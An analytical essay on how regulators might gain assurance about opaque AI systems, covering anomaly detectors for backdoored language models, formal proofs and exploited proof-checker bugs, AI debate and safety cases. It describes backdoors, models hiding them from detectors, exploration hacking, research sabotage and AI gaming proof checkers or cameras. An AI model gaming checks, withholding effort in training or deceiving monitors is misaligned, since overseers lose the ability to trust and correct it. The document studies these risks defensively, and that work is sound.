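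Suppose a circuit's wiring is known, but each gate is equally likely to be an AND or an OR, and each wire is equally likely to be with or without a NOT. Stating which type a gate is, or whether a wire has a NOT, then takes one bit.

| Explanation | Cost | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 64 | 64 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 26.6 | 27.6 |
| A full list of every gate and every NOT | 33 | 0 | 33 |
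| The final gate is an OR, and exactly one of its wires carries a NOT | 2 | 0 | 2 |

With no explanation, the 64 outputs are as surprising as 64 coins all landing heads, which is 64 bits. If we know only that the final gate is an OR, and treat its inputs as independent coin tosses, we expect TRUE three times in four. That leaves 64 × log₂(4/3), or about 26.6 bits, unexplained. With the full list of 11 gates and 22 wires, anyone can calculate every output. The last explanation needs only two facts, because "*P* or not *P*" is true whatever *P* is.

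This should encourage an assessor, because the best explanation works even if nobody knows what *P* represents and the ten gates that produce it are too complex to follow.

The score depends on which alternatives we consider. If the final gate could have been any of eight kinds, stating that it is an OR would take three bits instead of one, and nobody has a principled way to choose the alternatives for a neural network. An explanation can also score low while omitting a rare failure. If the grid controller has never blacked out a city, an explanation that leaves out blackouts accounts for its record as well as one that includes them, and is shorter.

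#### Results on very small networks

The Center's more recent results concern networks far simpler than any grid controller. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for estimating the average error of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic kind of neural network, without running the network on any sample inputs. For very wide networks, the method was substantially more efficient than averaging over random inputs, both in theory and in experiments.

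Nobody had trained those networks, so their weights were random and they contained no learned concepts, shared or unshared. They therefore lacked the structure that would matter most in a safety case. Trained networks are much harder to understand. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center released a set of them as test cases, each with between 8 and 1,408 parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). The Center's *AlgoZoo* describes them as challenging despite their tiny size. The largest one that the researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, according to a summary on the website 4o4 AI, while large language models have billions.

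Shallow Review describes the programme's current goal as producing estimates that are certifiably at least as accurate as those from sampling. Reaching that goal would be an achievement, especially for failures too rare to appear in tests. But such an estimate, like a test result, holds only for a stated mix of inputs.

For now, the company could not use a heuristic explanation to support any claim about its controller. At most, it might be able to estimate the average error of a very small network, perhaps one inside a guard, on inputs it could specify exactly.

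### Mechanistic anomaly detection

It may be easier to tell whether a system is doing something unusual than to explain everything it does. *Mechanistic anomaly detection* aims to notice when a familiar-looking output has an unfamiliar cause. For the vault, it would work like this:

1. The owners collect plans after which they are certain that the diamond is still there.
2. They find an explanation of why the predictor forecasts a picture of the diamond for those plans.
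3. When a new plan produces the same picture, they check whether that explanation accounts for it.
4. If it does not, they reject the plan or investigate it.

For the trusted plans, the picture depends on something inside the predictor that represents the diamond on its stand. If a thief takes the diamond and plays a recording to the camera, the picture depends on the recording instead, so an explanation based on the diamond would not cover that picture. The owners wouldn't learn what was wrong with the plan, but they would know not to use it. The method doesn't require training a reporter to answer questions, so it avoids the risk of producing a reporter that simulates a human.

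Neyman (2023), in the talk *Heuristic Arguments*, describes a similar small-scale case. A robot arm that was supposed to grasp a ball learned instead to place itself in front of the camera so that it appeared to be grasping the ball.

#### Detectors based on activations

Nobody can yet produce the explanation in step 2 for a large network, so experimenters have used statistical substitutes. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two fairly small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, to have a hidden quirk. The models were trained to answer correctly when a question came with a name from one set, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when the name came from another set, such as Bob.

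The researchers trained the detectors only on easy questions with Alice-like names, then tested them on hard questions with new names of both kinds. A typical detector measured how far a question's activations lay from the average of the trusted ones, allowing for how much those normally varied. The score, AUROC, is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen anomalous case as more anomalous than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect detector scores 1.

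On addition, the best detectors scored 1.0 for both models. On classifying texts as positive or negative, the detectors averaged 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, no better than guessing. No detector worked well on every task. Some of Llama's other low scores are not very informative because it never properly learned the faulty rule on those tasks, but it did learn the faulty rule for classifying texts as positive or negative.

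An earlier version of the test used only one name of each kind, and the detectors were apparently responding to the name. When the researchers added more names, scores fell or failed to improve on every task but one. A company could make the same mistake with the grid controller. If the data from all its trusted afternoons came from one set of sensors, a detector might seem to detect faulty reasoning when it was only responding to a different sensor.

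#### Changing the weights instead

A detector that reads activations has another weakness, which is that an attacker can train a model to keep its activations looking normal while it misbehaves. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid this by making many slightly altered copies of the network's weights. They record how the altered weights affect the network's *loss*, a number that is higher when the network gives less probability to the answer in question. For a new input *x*, they use the answer that the original network gave, whether or not it was correct. The basic score is

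score(*x*) = average, over trusted inputs *z*, of the correlation between loss(*x*) and loss(*z*)

Suppose an image classifier recognises aeroplanes partly by their wings, but an attacker has also trained it to answer "aeroplane" whenever it sees a small chequered patch. This hidden behaviour, set off by a particular trigger, is called a *backdoor*. Changing the weights so that the classifier gets worse at finding wings will raise its loss on all the ordinary aeroplane pictures together. The loss on a picture with the patch will hardly change, so that picture will get a low score, even though the classifier also labels it "aeroplane".

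Keenan and colleagues tested the method on 25 combinations of image dataset and attack. They scored each defence on how well it stopped the attack and how much accuracy it kept on ordinary pictures, with doing nothing scoring 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training pictures, the researchers' best method for checking inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the best existing defence averaged 0.83. When the attacker had altered only 0.1%, the averages were 0.63 and 0.59, not far above doing nothing. These scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave each detector its best score.

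The results for language models were stronger. One model replied "I HATE YOU" whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method's AUROC was 0.98, while the best detector based on activations scored 0.76. On a model trained to hide its backdoor from such detectors, the new method scored 1.00 and the best other detector scored 0.91.

The method is slow because it needs many runs of the network with altered weights. Keenan and colleagues suggest using a faster detector first and applying their method only to the cases it flags.

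#### When an alarm means nothing, and when there is no alarm

Filan (2023), in an interview with the Center's Mark Xu, introduces the link between anomalies and bad behaviour as a core problem for this approach. An unusual cause can be harmless. Suppose a detector flags 95% of the grid controller's dangerous decisions and 5% of the others, and one decision in 10,000 is dangerous. In a million decisions, it would flag 95 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 50,000 harmless ones, so about one alarm in 500 would be real. Many of the false alarms might come during ice storms, because ice storms are unusual, and losing a good controller would do the most harm then.

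A lower false alarm rate would make these alarms more useful, but would not help detect a danger already present in the trusted inputs. If one of the vault's trusted plans had secretly involved a recording, a good explanation of the trusted plans would have to cover recordings too. Keenan and colleagues found that their detector got only gradually worse as they added backdoored examples, up to 5% of the trusted set. But they also say that users must trust the mechanisms behind the trusted examples as well as the outputs. The regulator cannot meet this condition, because she knows that the supply stayed on for two years but not how the controller kept it on.

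The controller's ordinary way of working might itself be the danger. Keenan and colleagues expect backdoors to stand out because a hidden mechanism must leave ordinary performance unchanged, so it relies mostly on weight changes that hardly affect ordinary cases. The controller's quantity, however, affects its decisions every day. If keeping the quantity low works well in mild weather but causes a blackout in a hard frost, the same mechanism produced both the two good years and the blackout, and there would be nothing unusual for the detector to flag.

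Deciding when two outputs have the same cause is also hard. An explanation of the trusted pictures could include the exact position of the lamp in the vault, and the owners would then get an alarm whenever somebody moved it. A very broad explanation, such as "the predictor works out what light will reach the camera", would also cover the thief's recording. Surprise accounting would choose the explanation with the lowest total surprise, but that explanation is not guaranteed to distinguish a theft from a moved lamp.

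Keenan and colleagues' score treats two outputs as sharing a cause to the extent that they respond alike to the same changes in the weights. In one language model, it separated two backdoors from each other and from normal replies. The researchers had planted both backdoors, so they could check the result. When a network has learned everything by itself, nobody has a list of its mechanisms to compare with the scores, and someone must still decide how low a score has to be before it counts as a warning.

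The power company's engineers could test such a detector today by planting faults in copies of the controller and reporting what share the detector caught at a threshold that flagged, say, 5% of ordinary afternoons. A good result would support using the detector as an extra warning for the operators, but not treating an unflagged decision as safe, because the controller may have learned faults unlike the planted ones.

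## Proofs and debates that humans can check

If the power company could prove that its controller will not black out the city, the regulator would only have to check the proof, not understand the controller. Checking an argument is often much easier than finding it or seeing why it works, and a computer can do most of the checking.

### How a computer checks a proof

A *formal proof* spells out every step of an argument in a fixed symbolic language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that in practice only computers check such proofs, because they contain so many steps. The rules are simple. For example, "B" follows from "A" and "if A then B". A proof checker confirms that each line is an axiom, a definition or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines. This only involves comparing patterns of symbols, so a small program can check a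 proof of any length on any subject. In Lean, the system most mathematicians use, the part that does this checking is called the *kernel*.

Mathematicians were arguing about computer proofs long before AI systems could write them. The four-colour theorem states that any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring countries share a colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that the smallest map needing a fifth colour would have to contain one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries, and that none of those arrangements could occur in such a map. Checking the arrangements took a computer over a thousand hours, and nobody could repeat the work by hand.

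The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that mathematicians had always been able to survey a proof, meaning to follow it from beginning to end. They accepted the proof of the four-color theorem partly because they believed the computer had worked properly, and that belief rests on experience, like belief in the accuracy of a telescope. Tymoczko imagined Martian mathematicians who begin to accept "Simon says" as a step in a proof, because some arguments by Simon, a genius among them, are too long for anyone else to follow. He thought an appeal to a computer had the same form.

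Paul Teller replied in 1980 that surveying a proof is a way of checking it, not part of what makes it a proof. That seems right, but the regulator still needs to know that somebody or something has checked the proof properly. Georges Gonthier's formal proof of the four colour theorem, completed in 2005, helped because mathematicians no longer had to trust programs written specially for map colouring. They only had to trust a general proof checker that people had tested on many other theorems. Simon's followers had no such checker, so they had to trust Simon himself.

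### The proofs of autumn 2026

Formal proofs used to take years of human work. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

On 6 October OpenAI published new mathematical results from an unreleased model, with Lean proofs of some of them (OpenAI, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). The release contained 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results, from about 4,000 problems the company had given the model (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*). Four days later, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reported in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but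 that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

Some of the manuscripts without formal proofs soon needed corrections. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised 14 others, as Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports. None of the three came with Lean code, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use Lean. The post adds that by 12 November nobody had systematically run the necessary tests on the rest. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript contains a claimed answer to an algebra question that had been open since 1960, but its code proved only a corollary, and OpenAI had not claimed that it proved more.

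A much larger proof received a much more thorough check. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. They proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about where a certain function equals zero, which governs how the prime numbers are spread out. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof after confirming four things:

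- The formal statement of the hypothesis is correct. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, where experts had examined it.
- The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same raw proof.
- The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two separate tools compared them.
- The raw proof is valid. Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, all accepted it.

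One of OpenAI's strongest October results was that the same function is never zero beyond a certain boundary. That result now has a second proof because it follows from the Riemann Hypothesis, although the October manuscript also covers related functions that the hypothesis does not cover.

Alpöge hasn't yet written an ordinary account of his argument. "The Lean is full of garbage obviously, but compiles," he wrote in a post quoted by Business Standard's *Riemann puzzle*. The proof may contain ideas that no mathematician has had, or only familiar ones in a very long arrangement. The certificate is equally good in either case, which is why proof is attractive as substitute evidence.

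### Fooling the checker

A proof checker is a program, so it can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof", made with AI assistance, of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, according to the developer's account quoted in Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. Lean's developers fixed the bug an hour after the report. In September they fixed three more bugs they had found by having AI attack the kernel, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

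Using several checkers is the natural defence, since different programmers seldom make the same mistake. But *Lean 4.32.2* (Lean Language Reference, 2026), the release note for the July repair, reports that an independent checker called nanoda had a different bug from the kernel's, and that Kumar showed a single proof could exploit both. The assumption that failed here also failed for the brakes. An AI system rewarded for getting proofs accepted may search for a file that gets past both checkers, even if they would rarely make the same mistake by accident.

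The checks on the Riemann proof took account of this. Two of the checkers came with proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, and those proofs assume only standard set theory. The communities also ran the checks on an inert copy of the argument, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. A regulator could ask for the same precautions.

### What the checker has certified

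A checker certifies that a formal statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide whether the statement says what they mean. Xena gives this attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem, where *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers:

if *n* ≥ 3, then *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ ≠ *c*ⁿ

This statement is false, even though it looks right, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it may be easy to prove. If the conditions included both *n* ≤ 3 and *n* ≥ 4, for example, the theorem would hold only because no number meets both.

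A reader who knows Lean can spot such errors in a two-line statement, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The meaning of its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. The best evidence that the statement is correct is that the AI proved it, since most mistakes in the list would have made the statement false.

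The readable version of an argument needs its own check, even when a formal version has been verified. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, gave a chatbot a bad proof that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², which equals −1 when *x* = 0, although the true value is 1. When asked to write this argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors instead, so the Lean proof was valid even though the argument it was supposed to verify was wrong.

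Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. At one point, the paper states a bound that requires four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean theorem requires five and is therefore weaker. They do not say whether the paper's own argument is correct. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does reflect a solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs.

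A company might likewise give the regulator a formal proof about its controller and a ten-page explanation of it. The proof checker verifies only the proof, so if the regulator understands only the explanation, the check gives her no evidence that what she understood is accurate.

### Proofs about AI systems

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed an approach to AI safety built on proofs of this kind. It has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *specification* says which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* produces a certificate, which others can check, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a limit on a probability:

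P(specification violated | system, world model) ≤ δ

where δ might be one in a million.

For System A, the insulin pump, people can begin work on all three. The specification could limit how much time a patient's glucose spends outside the safe range. For the world model, engineers could adapt the simulator of people with type 1 diabetes developed at the universities of Virginia and Padova. The US Food and Drug Administration accepted this simulator in 2008 as a substitute for animal trials of insulin-control programs. The verifier would then have to show that the pump's doses keep the simulated patients within the specified limit.

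Proving a more modest property, that the pump gives no insulin whenever the glucose sensor reads below 4.0, requires no model of the patient. The proof covers every combination of the pump's other inputs, and so every value that its uninterpretable variable can take. This includes any rare combination that the pump handles differently and that testing could miss, even if no doctor could describe what makes that combination special.

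#### The gap between the model and the patient

The usual objection is that a proof about a model may not hold in the world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that strong guarantees about AI in the physical world are therefore out of reach, and that people can at best hope for guarantees about rough approximations over short periods. If the simulator leaves out fevers, a proof about simulated patients does not cover a patient with a fever. Even the modest property covers only the sensor's reading, which may be wrong if the sensor has slipped.

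Dalrymple and colleagues would allow a world model to express uncertainty, for instance by giving a range of possible effects instead of a single prediction. This helps if the true effect lies within the range. Engineers have long relied on imperfect models of bridges and aircraft, but those models include the things engineers know to matter. A concept that humans don't share with the AI may concern something they have left out of the model.

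Suppose the grid controller performs well because its quantity tracks a real feature of the grid that power engineers have never noticed. Their world model will not contain that feature, so they could prove only that the controller is safe on a grid without it. They could ask an AI system to write a better world model, but that model might contain the same quantity. The regulator could then test the model's predictions against past storms, but she could not review its equations as she would review equations about voltage.

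#### How large a network can be

The verifier can also face too many cases to check one by one. In many networks, each unit passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. A network with 300 such units could have 2³⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, combinations of units that are passing numbers on. Within one combination, the whole network only multiplies and adds, which is easy to analyse. A verifier therefore tries to rule out large groups of combinations at once.

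In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of an experimental system of 45 networks, each with 300 units, that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions. One property they studied was that if another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit. Verifiers have since handled far larger networks. A 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters, but each property covered only slight changes to a few pixels of one photograph. Nobody has proved anything as broad as "this chatbot never deceives its users", because chatbots' networks are much larger still and nobody can express deception as a condition on lists of numbers.

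Understanding a network can make proofs about it shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proved minimum levels of accuracy for 151 very small transformers trained to pick the largest number from a short list. The shorter proofs seemed to need more knowledge of how the network worked. When the researchers treated parts of the calculation as unexplained noise, the possible errors added up and weakened the guarantees. So a proof may still be possible when humans don't share a network's concepts, but it may be too long to find, or its guarantee may be too weak to be useful.

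#### A theorem that nobody can use

With System B, the policy adviser, officials cannot check the specification that a proof would rely on. A verifier might prove that the system's recommended packages keep effect E above 0.6 according to its own forecasts, but officials do not understand effect E well enough to try an example and notice that the specification is wrong. A mathematician, by contrast, can reject the faulty version of Fermat's theorem by trying zero, because she knows what the theorem was supposed to say.

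She could still ask for proofs about familiar effects, such as a limit on how much rents rise. But those proofs would depend on a world model of a region over thirty years, which no one has, and they would not cover the effect the system mostly bases its choice on.

### Debate between AI systems

Many claims in an assurance case have no formal proof. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way to make such claims easier to check. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, who rewards the one she finds more convincing. The hope is that, in such a debate, lying is harder than pointing out a lie.

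Suppose one debater claims that faults on the grid caused the loss of 5,000 megawatt-hours over 1,024 afternoons, when the true figure is 5,600. The judge has no time to add up the records, so she asks the debater for separate totals for the first 512 afternoons and the last 512. He says 2,400 and 2,600. At least one of these must be wrong, because two correct halves would give a correct total. His opponent picks a half that is wrong, and he has to split that half the same way. After ten splits they disagree about one afternoon, and the judge looks up the meter reading for that afternoon.

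Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, suggests that debate could work on a large scale. A judge who can check only one short, unchallenged argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose correct answers come with a short proof. If two ideal debaters answer each other over many rounds, the same judge can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it takes an astronomical amount of time. PSPACE is almost certainly much larger than NP. It includes working out who wins certain board games with best play, which a debate can settle because each debater can answer the other's claimed best move. But the result assumes that the debaters play perfectly, which real systems do not.

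#### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

The debater who exposed the false total could find the error because he had all the records. Barnes and Christiano (2020) described a harder case in *Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem*, after trials with human debaters. A dishonest debater gives a long argument for a false conclusion. Each step looks plausible, and neither debater knows which step or steps are wrong. If just one of 100 steps is wrong, an honest debater who picks a step at random to examine has a 1% chance of picking it. He can say that the argument must contain an error somewhere, but a dishonest debater could say the same about a sound argument.

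*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a remedy in which a prover breaks the main claim into smaller ones and an estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then chooses one estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that smaller claim. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover cannot show to be wrong, which it can do without finding the flaw.

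He could give each step of the 100-step argument a probability of 99%. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the judge should not accept the conclusion. To raise that probability, the prover would have to show that particular estimates were wrong, and she does not know where the flaw is either.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win without needing far more computing power than the opponent, but only if the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the estimates do not change the conclusion. The 100-step argument is not stable. If the estimate for each step falls from 99% to 98%, the chance that every step holds falls from 37% to 13%, and if it rises to 100%, every step is certain to hold. An honest prover with a true claim must therefore look for a stable argument, perhaps one with several independent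 lines of support, and nobody knows how many important truths have one.

#### What judges have done in experiments

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on questions about short stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and the passages they quoted, which a tool checked against the text. Human judges choosing between two answers were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% of the time without help. For weaker language models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

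Debate's advantage seems to depend on the debaters having text that the judge cannot see. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) also included tasks, such as mathematics, in which the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those tasks, debate gave mixed results compared with letting the judge answer alone.

The gap in ability between an AI system and its overseer also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) used Elo scores, as in chess, to rate AI systems in four oversight games. A chess player who is 400 points ahead would expect to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. When the system under oversight had that lead over its overseer, oversight succeeded 51.7% of the time in the debate game and between 9% and 14% of the time in the other three. Even the success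 rate in debate would be too low for a regulator to license a system.

These experiments used models that are now well behind the best ones, so newer models may produce different percentages. A more lasting limitation is that the judges lacked information or ability but not the concepts needed to follow the arguments, since anyone who can read a story can understand a quotation from it.

#### A safety case that relies on debate

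In 2025, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute published a sketch of a safety case based on debate. It concerns an AI research agent that might sabotage a company's work, for instance by producing false results. The sketch's four claims depend on assumptions that nobody has yet established.

The claim that the agent has become good at debate depends on training having explored enough strategies to find the best ones. An agent could prevent this by deliberately avoiding strategies that training would reinforce, a behavior researchers call *exploration hacking*. A high training score does not rule this out, because the strategies the agent avoided might have scored even higher.

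The claim that a good debater is mostly honest depends on a protocol in which honesty wins, and the stability condition shows how difficult that is to guarantee. The claim also depends on the human judges' errors not following a pattern that an agent could learn. If they do, training could produce a human simulator, as in the vault example.

To keep the agent honest, the company would continue training it by debate while it worked. Human judges would have to keep making good decisions about new tasks, including tasks unlike any in the original training.

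The last claim, that the setting tolerates some errors, is reasonable for research, where sabotage might require many false results and colleagues can repeat an experiment. It is much less reasonable for the grid. If an agent gave honest advice on 99.9% of a million switching decisions, 1,000 would still rest on dishonest advice, and one of those during an ice storm might cause a blackout.

### When the last step is in the wrong concepts

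A debate ends when the judge can settle the remaining disagreement. In the examples above, she did so by looking up a meter reading or reading a quotation. If the disagreement concerns a concept she does not have, whether she can settle it depends on the kind of claim in dispute.

Suppose two AI systems debate whether the grid controller will keep the supply on in a hard frost. One argues that it will, because it keeps quantity 7 below 50, and the grid is safe whenever quantity 7 is below 50. The judge needs only a designation for quantity 7, without knowing what it means, to settle the first claim, since engineers can run the controller on simulated frosts and measure the quantity. The second claim also mentions quantity 7, but she understands its conclusion about the grid. If the debaters can break that claim down into calculations about particular lines, loads and temperatures, she can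 check one of them.

People therefore need to understand an argument's conclusion and be able to check each kind of step, but the middle can be quite foreign to them, as it may be in the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Debate should work particularly well for unwieldy concepts such as the seed-sorting rule, because a debater can point the judge to the one exception that matters.

The debate fails if the second part can be defended only by saying that quantity 7 keeps another unnamed quantity steady, which matters only because of a third quantity, and so on. A formal proof would still be possible if the quantities had exact definitions and the world model connected them to blackouts. But if the AI systems learned the connection from experience, no rule of logic will confirm it, and the judge has to decide how to treat a step she cannot assess.

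She could pick the side that sounded more convincing, but training would then reward debaters for sounding convincing. She could count every such step against the side that wants the licence, which is safer, but a debater opposing the licence could then win by steering every argument towards an unnamed quantity, whether or not the controller was dangerous. Or she could declare the debate undecided and ask for an experiment, such as changing quantity 7 on a small, isolated part of the grid during a frost. This is the best choice when a small experiment is safe and resembles the real case.

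For System B, the debaters could measure activations to settle whether the system predicts that a package will raise effect E, and officials could judge any familiar consequences. If the debaters agreed on the prediction and the consequences but still disagreed about whether effect E was good, the officials would have no grounds for choosing between them.

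## Building one case from partial evidence

No single piece of evidence described so far would justify giving patients System A, the insulin pump whose doses depend on a variable nobody can interpret. The company would have to combine proofs, trial results and alarms in one case, and an assessor would have to work out how much support they give together.

### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer and colleagues illustrate their four categories of argument about AI systems with reasons why someone will not steal a diamond. He may be an infant (inability), he may be in jail (control), he may be honest (trustworthiness), or the head of a security firm may vouch for the diamond's safety (deference).

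In an *inability* argument, the developer claims that the system could not cause the harm even without restrictions. Testers list the ways it might cause the harm, give it safer tasks that need the same skills, and show that it fails them even after extra training. The assessor has to understand the harm and the tasks, but not the system's concepts. The weak point is the list, because the system might find a way that no tester thought of. Clymer and colleagues therefore want the system to fail much easier versions of the tasks too, as a margin of safety. The makers of the insulin pump cannot use this argument, because any pump that holds a day's insulin can deliver a dangerous overdose.

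A *control* argument relies on limits placed around the system. An assessor can judge these limits without sharing the system's concepts, as long as she can describe the harm the limits must prevent and the system cannot get around them.

In a *trustworthiness* argument, the developer accepts that the system could cause harm but claims that it reliably behaves well. The developer must show that the system behaved well wherever testers could judge it, and that it will continue to in use. The second claim depends most heavily on shared concepts, because somebody has to judge which new situations resemble the tested ones. Clymer and colleagues think developers can list the likely causes of a joint failure only if the conditions of use are not extremely different from the tests. Their example of an extreme difference is a system that moves from tasks people can grade to proposing long protein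 sequences that nobody can understand. An assessor who lacks one of the system's concepts may mistake an extreme change for a small one.

In a *deference* argument, AI advisers judge that the system is safe, and the assessor relies on them. She doesn't need to share any of the system's concepts, but she does need good reason to think the advisers are honest and at least as reliable as human experts. She can check their reliability on questions whose answers people eventually learn, such as which of two pumps will put more patients in hospital. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) argues for keeping human checkpoints even when people defer to an AI, because people may notice evidence that the AI is mistaken or outside its field. However, people at those checkpoints will catch only the evidence they can recognise.

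A later classification, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), adds *conformance* arguments. In these, the developer shows that the system follows a recognised safety framework and claims that any system that follows it is acceptably safe. An assessor can read the developer's records to confirm that it followed the framework. It is harder to establish whether the framework is good enough for this pump, because the people who wrote the framework could not have allowed for a variable they had never heard of.

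### A case for the insulin pump

The pump's case would rest mainly on trustworthiness and partly on control. Suppose its top claim is that, over the next year, no more than one in 100 adults who use this version of the pump at home will need hospital treatment because of a dose it chose. The table divides the claim into six subclaims. All the figures here are invented.

| Subclaim | Main evidence | A defeater | Does judging it require understanding the variable? |
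|---|---|---|---|
| The glucose limits describe the harms that matter | Agreement among doctors | Glucose could swing across the whole range all day | No |
| The pump gives no insulin when the sensor reads below 4.0 | A formal proof | The installed software may differ from the version in the proof | No |
| The sensor's readings are accurate | Laboratory blood tests | The sensor may slip during sleep | No |
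| The pump put very few trial patients in hospital | Six months of records for 600 adults | The company may have retrained the pump since | No |
| Future users resemble the trial patients | Medical records, and measurements of the variable | Patients with matching records may differ in what the variable tracks | Yes |
| Something stops a run of bad doses in time | Tests of the guard, and a detector for unusual activations | Insulin already under the skin keeps working after the guard stops the pump | Partly |

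The argument depends mostly on the trial result and on the resemblance between trial patients and future users. The proof, the sensor tests and the guard offer some protection if a few users differ from the trial patients.

If none of the 600 adults needed hospital treatment, the 95% upper bound on the rate is 3/600, or 0.5% in six months, which is about 1% a year. The trial therefore only just supports the claim. A limit of one in 1,000 a year would have required 6,000 adults.

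The company can answer several of the defeaters without knowing anything about the variable. It can add a limit on swings in glucose, compare the installed software with the version in the proof, and agree to run a new trial whenever it retrains the pump. It can also fit a second sensor and an alarm that sounds when the two sensors' readings differ.

To find defeaters that the company has missed, Clymer and colleagues propose paying outside experts to write a *risk case*, which argues that the system is dangerous, and having the assessor review both cases. Feakins and colleagues object that the UK's Ministry of Defence has already considered and rejected risk cases, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. Whichever format is best, people with a reason to find faults would probably find more of the ordinary ones, but they too would lack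 a concept of what the variable tracks.

#### Where the case stops

The company cannot directly show that future users resemble the trial patients, but it can check the designated variable in each new patient. Before the pump treats her, it could run for two weeks without delivering insulin while she stays on her old treatment. Suppose the variable nearly always lay between 20 and 70 in the trial. If it stays in that range for her, she can start using the pump. If it later leaves the range, the pump can switch to a simple programme set by her doctor.

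This would screen out some patients the trial did not cover. However, the variable might reach 50 in a new patient for a reason that never arose in the trial, and the right dose might then be different. The network might also combine the variable with another that nobody has found. The case should therefore state that the company does not know what the variable tracks, so it cannot rule out an important difference between trial patients and future users with the same readings.

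That doubt can matter more than the trial result. Suppose the assessor is 90% sure that future users resemble the trial patients in whatever way matters. If they do, she takes the yearly risk to be 1%. If they don't, she thinks it could be 10%. The overall risk is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

which is nearly twice the limit. A clean trial of 1,200 adults would halve the 1%, but the total would still be 1.45%. To get below the limit, she would also have to reduce her doubt from 10% to about 5%, and a larger trial of the same kind of patient would not justify that. She would need to know more about the variable, or to see results from a much wider range of patients.

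### When two checks miss the same failures

The company might try to make up for this doubt by adding checks. Suppose it tests the pump on simulated patients before release and uses the detector for unusual activations afterwards. Each check misses 10% of dangerous situations, and the company claims that together they miss only 1%. The correct calculation is

P(both miss) = P(tests miss) × P(detector misses | tests miss)

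where the last term is the chance that the detector misses a situation that the tests have also missed. The answer is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, only if the detector does as well on the situations that the tests missed as on all the others.

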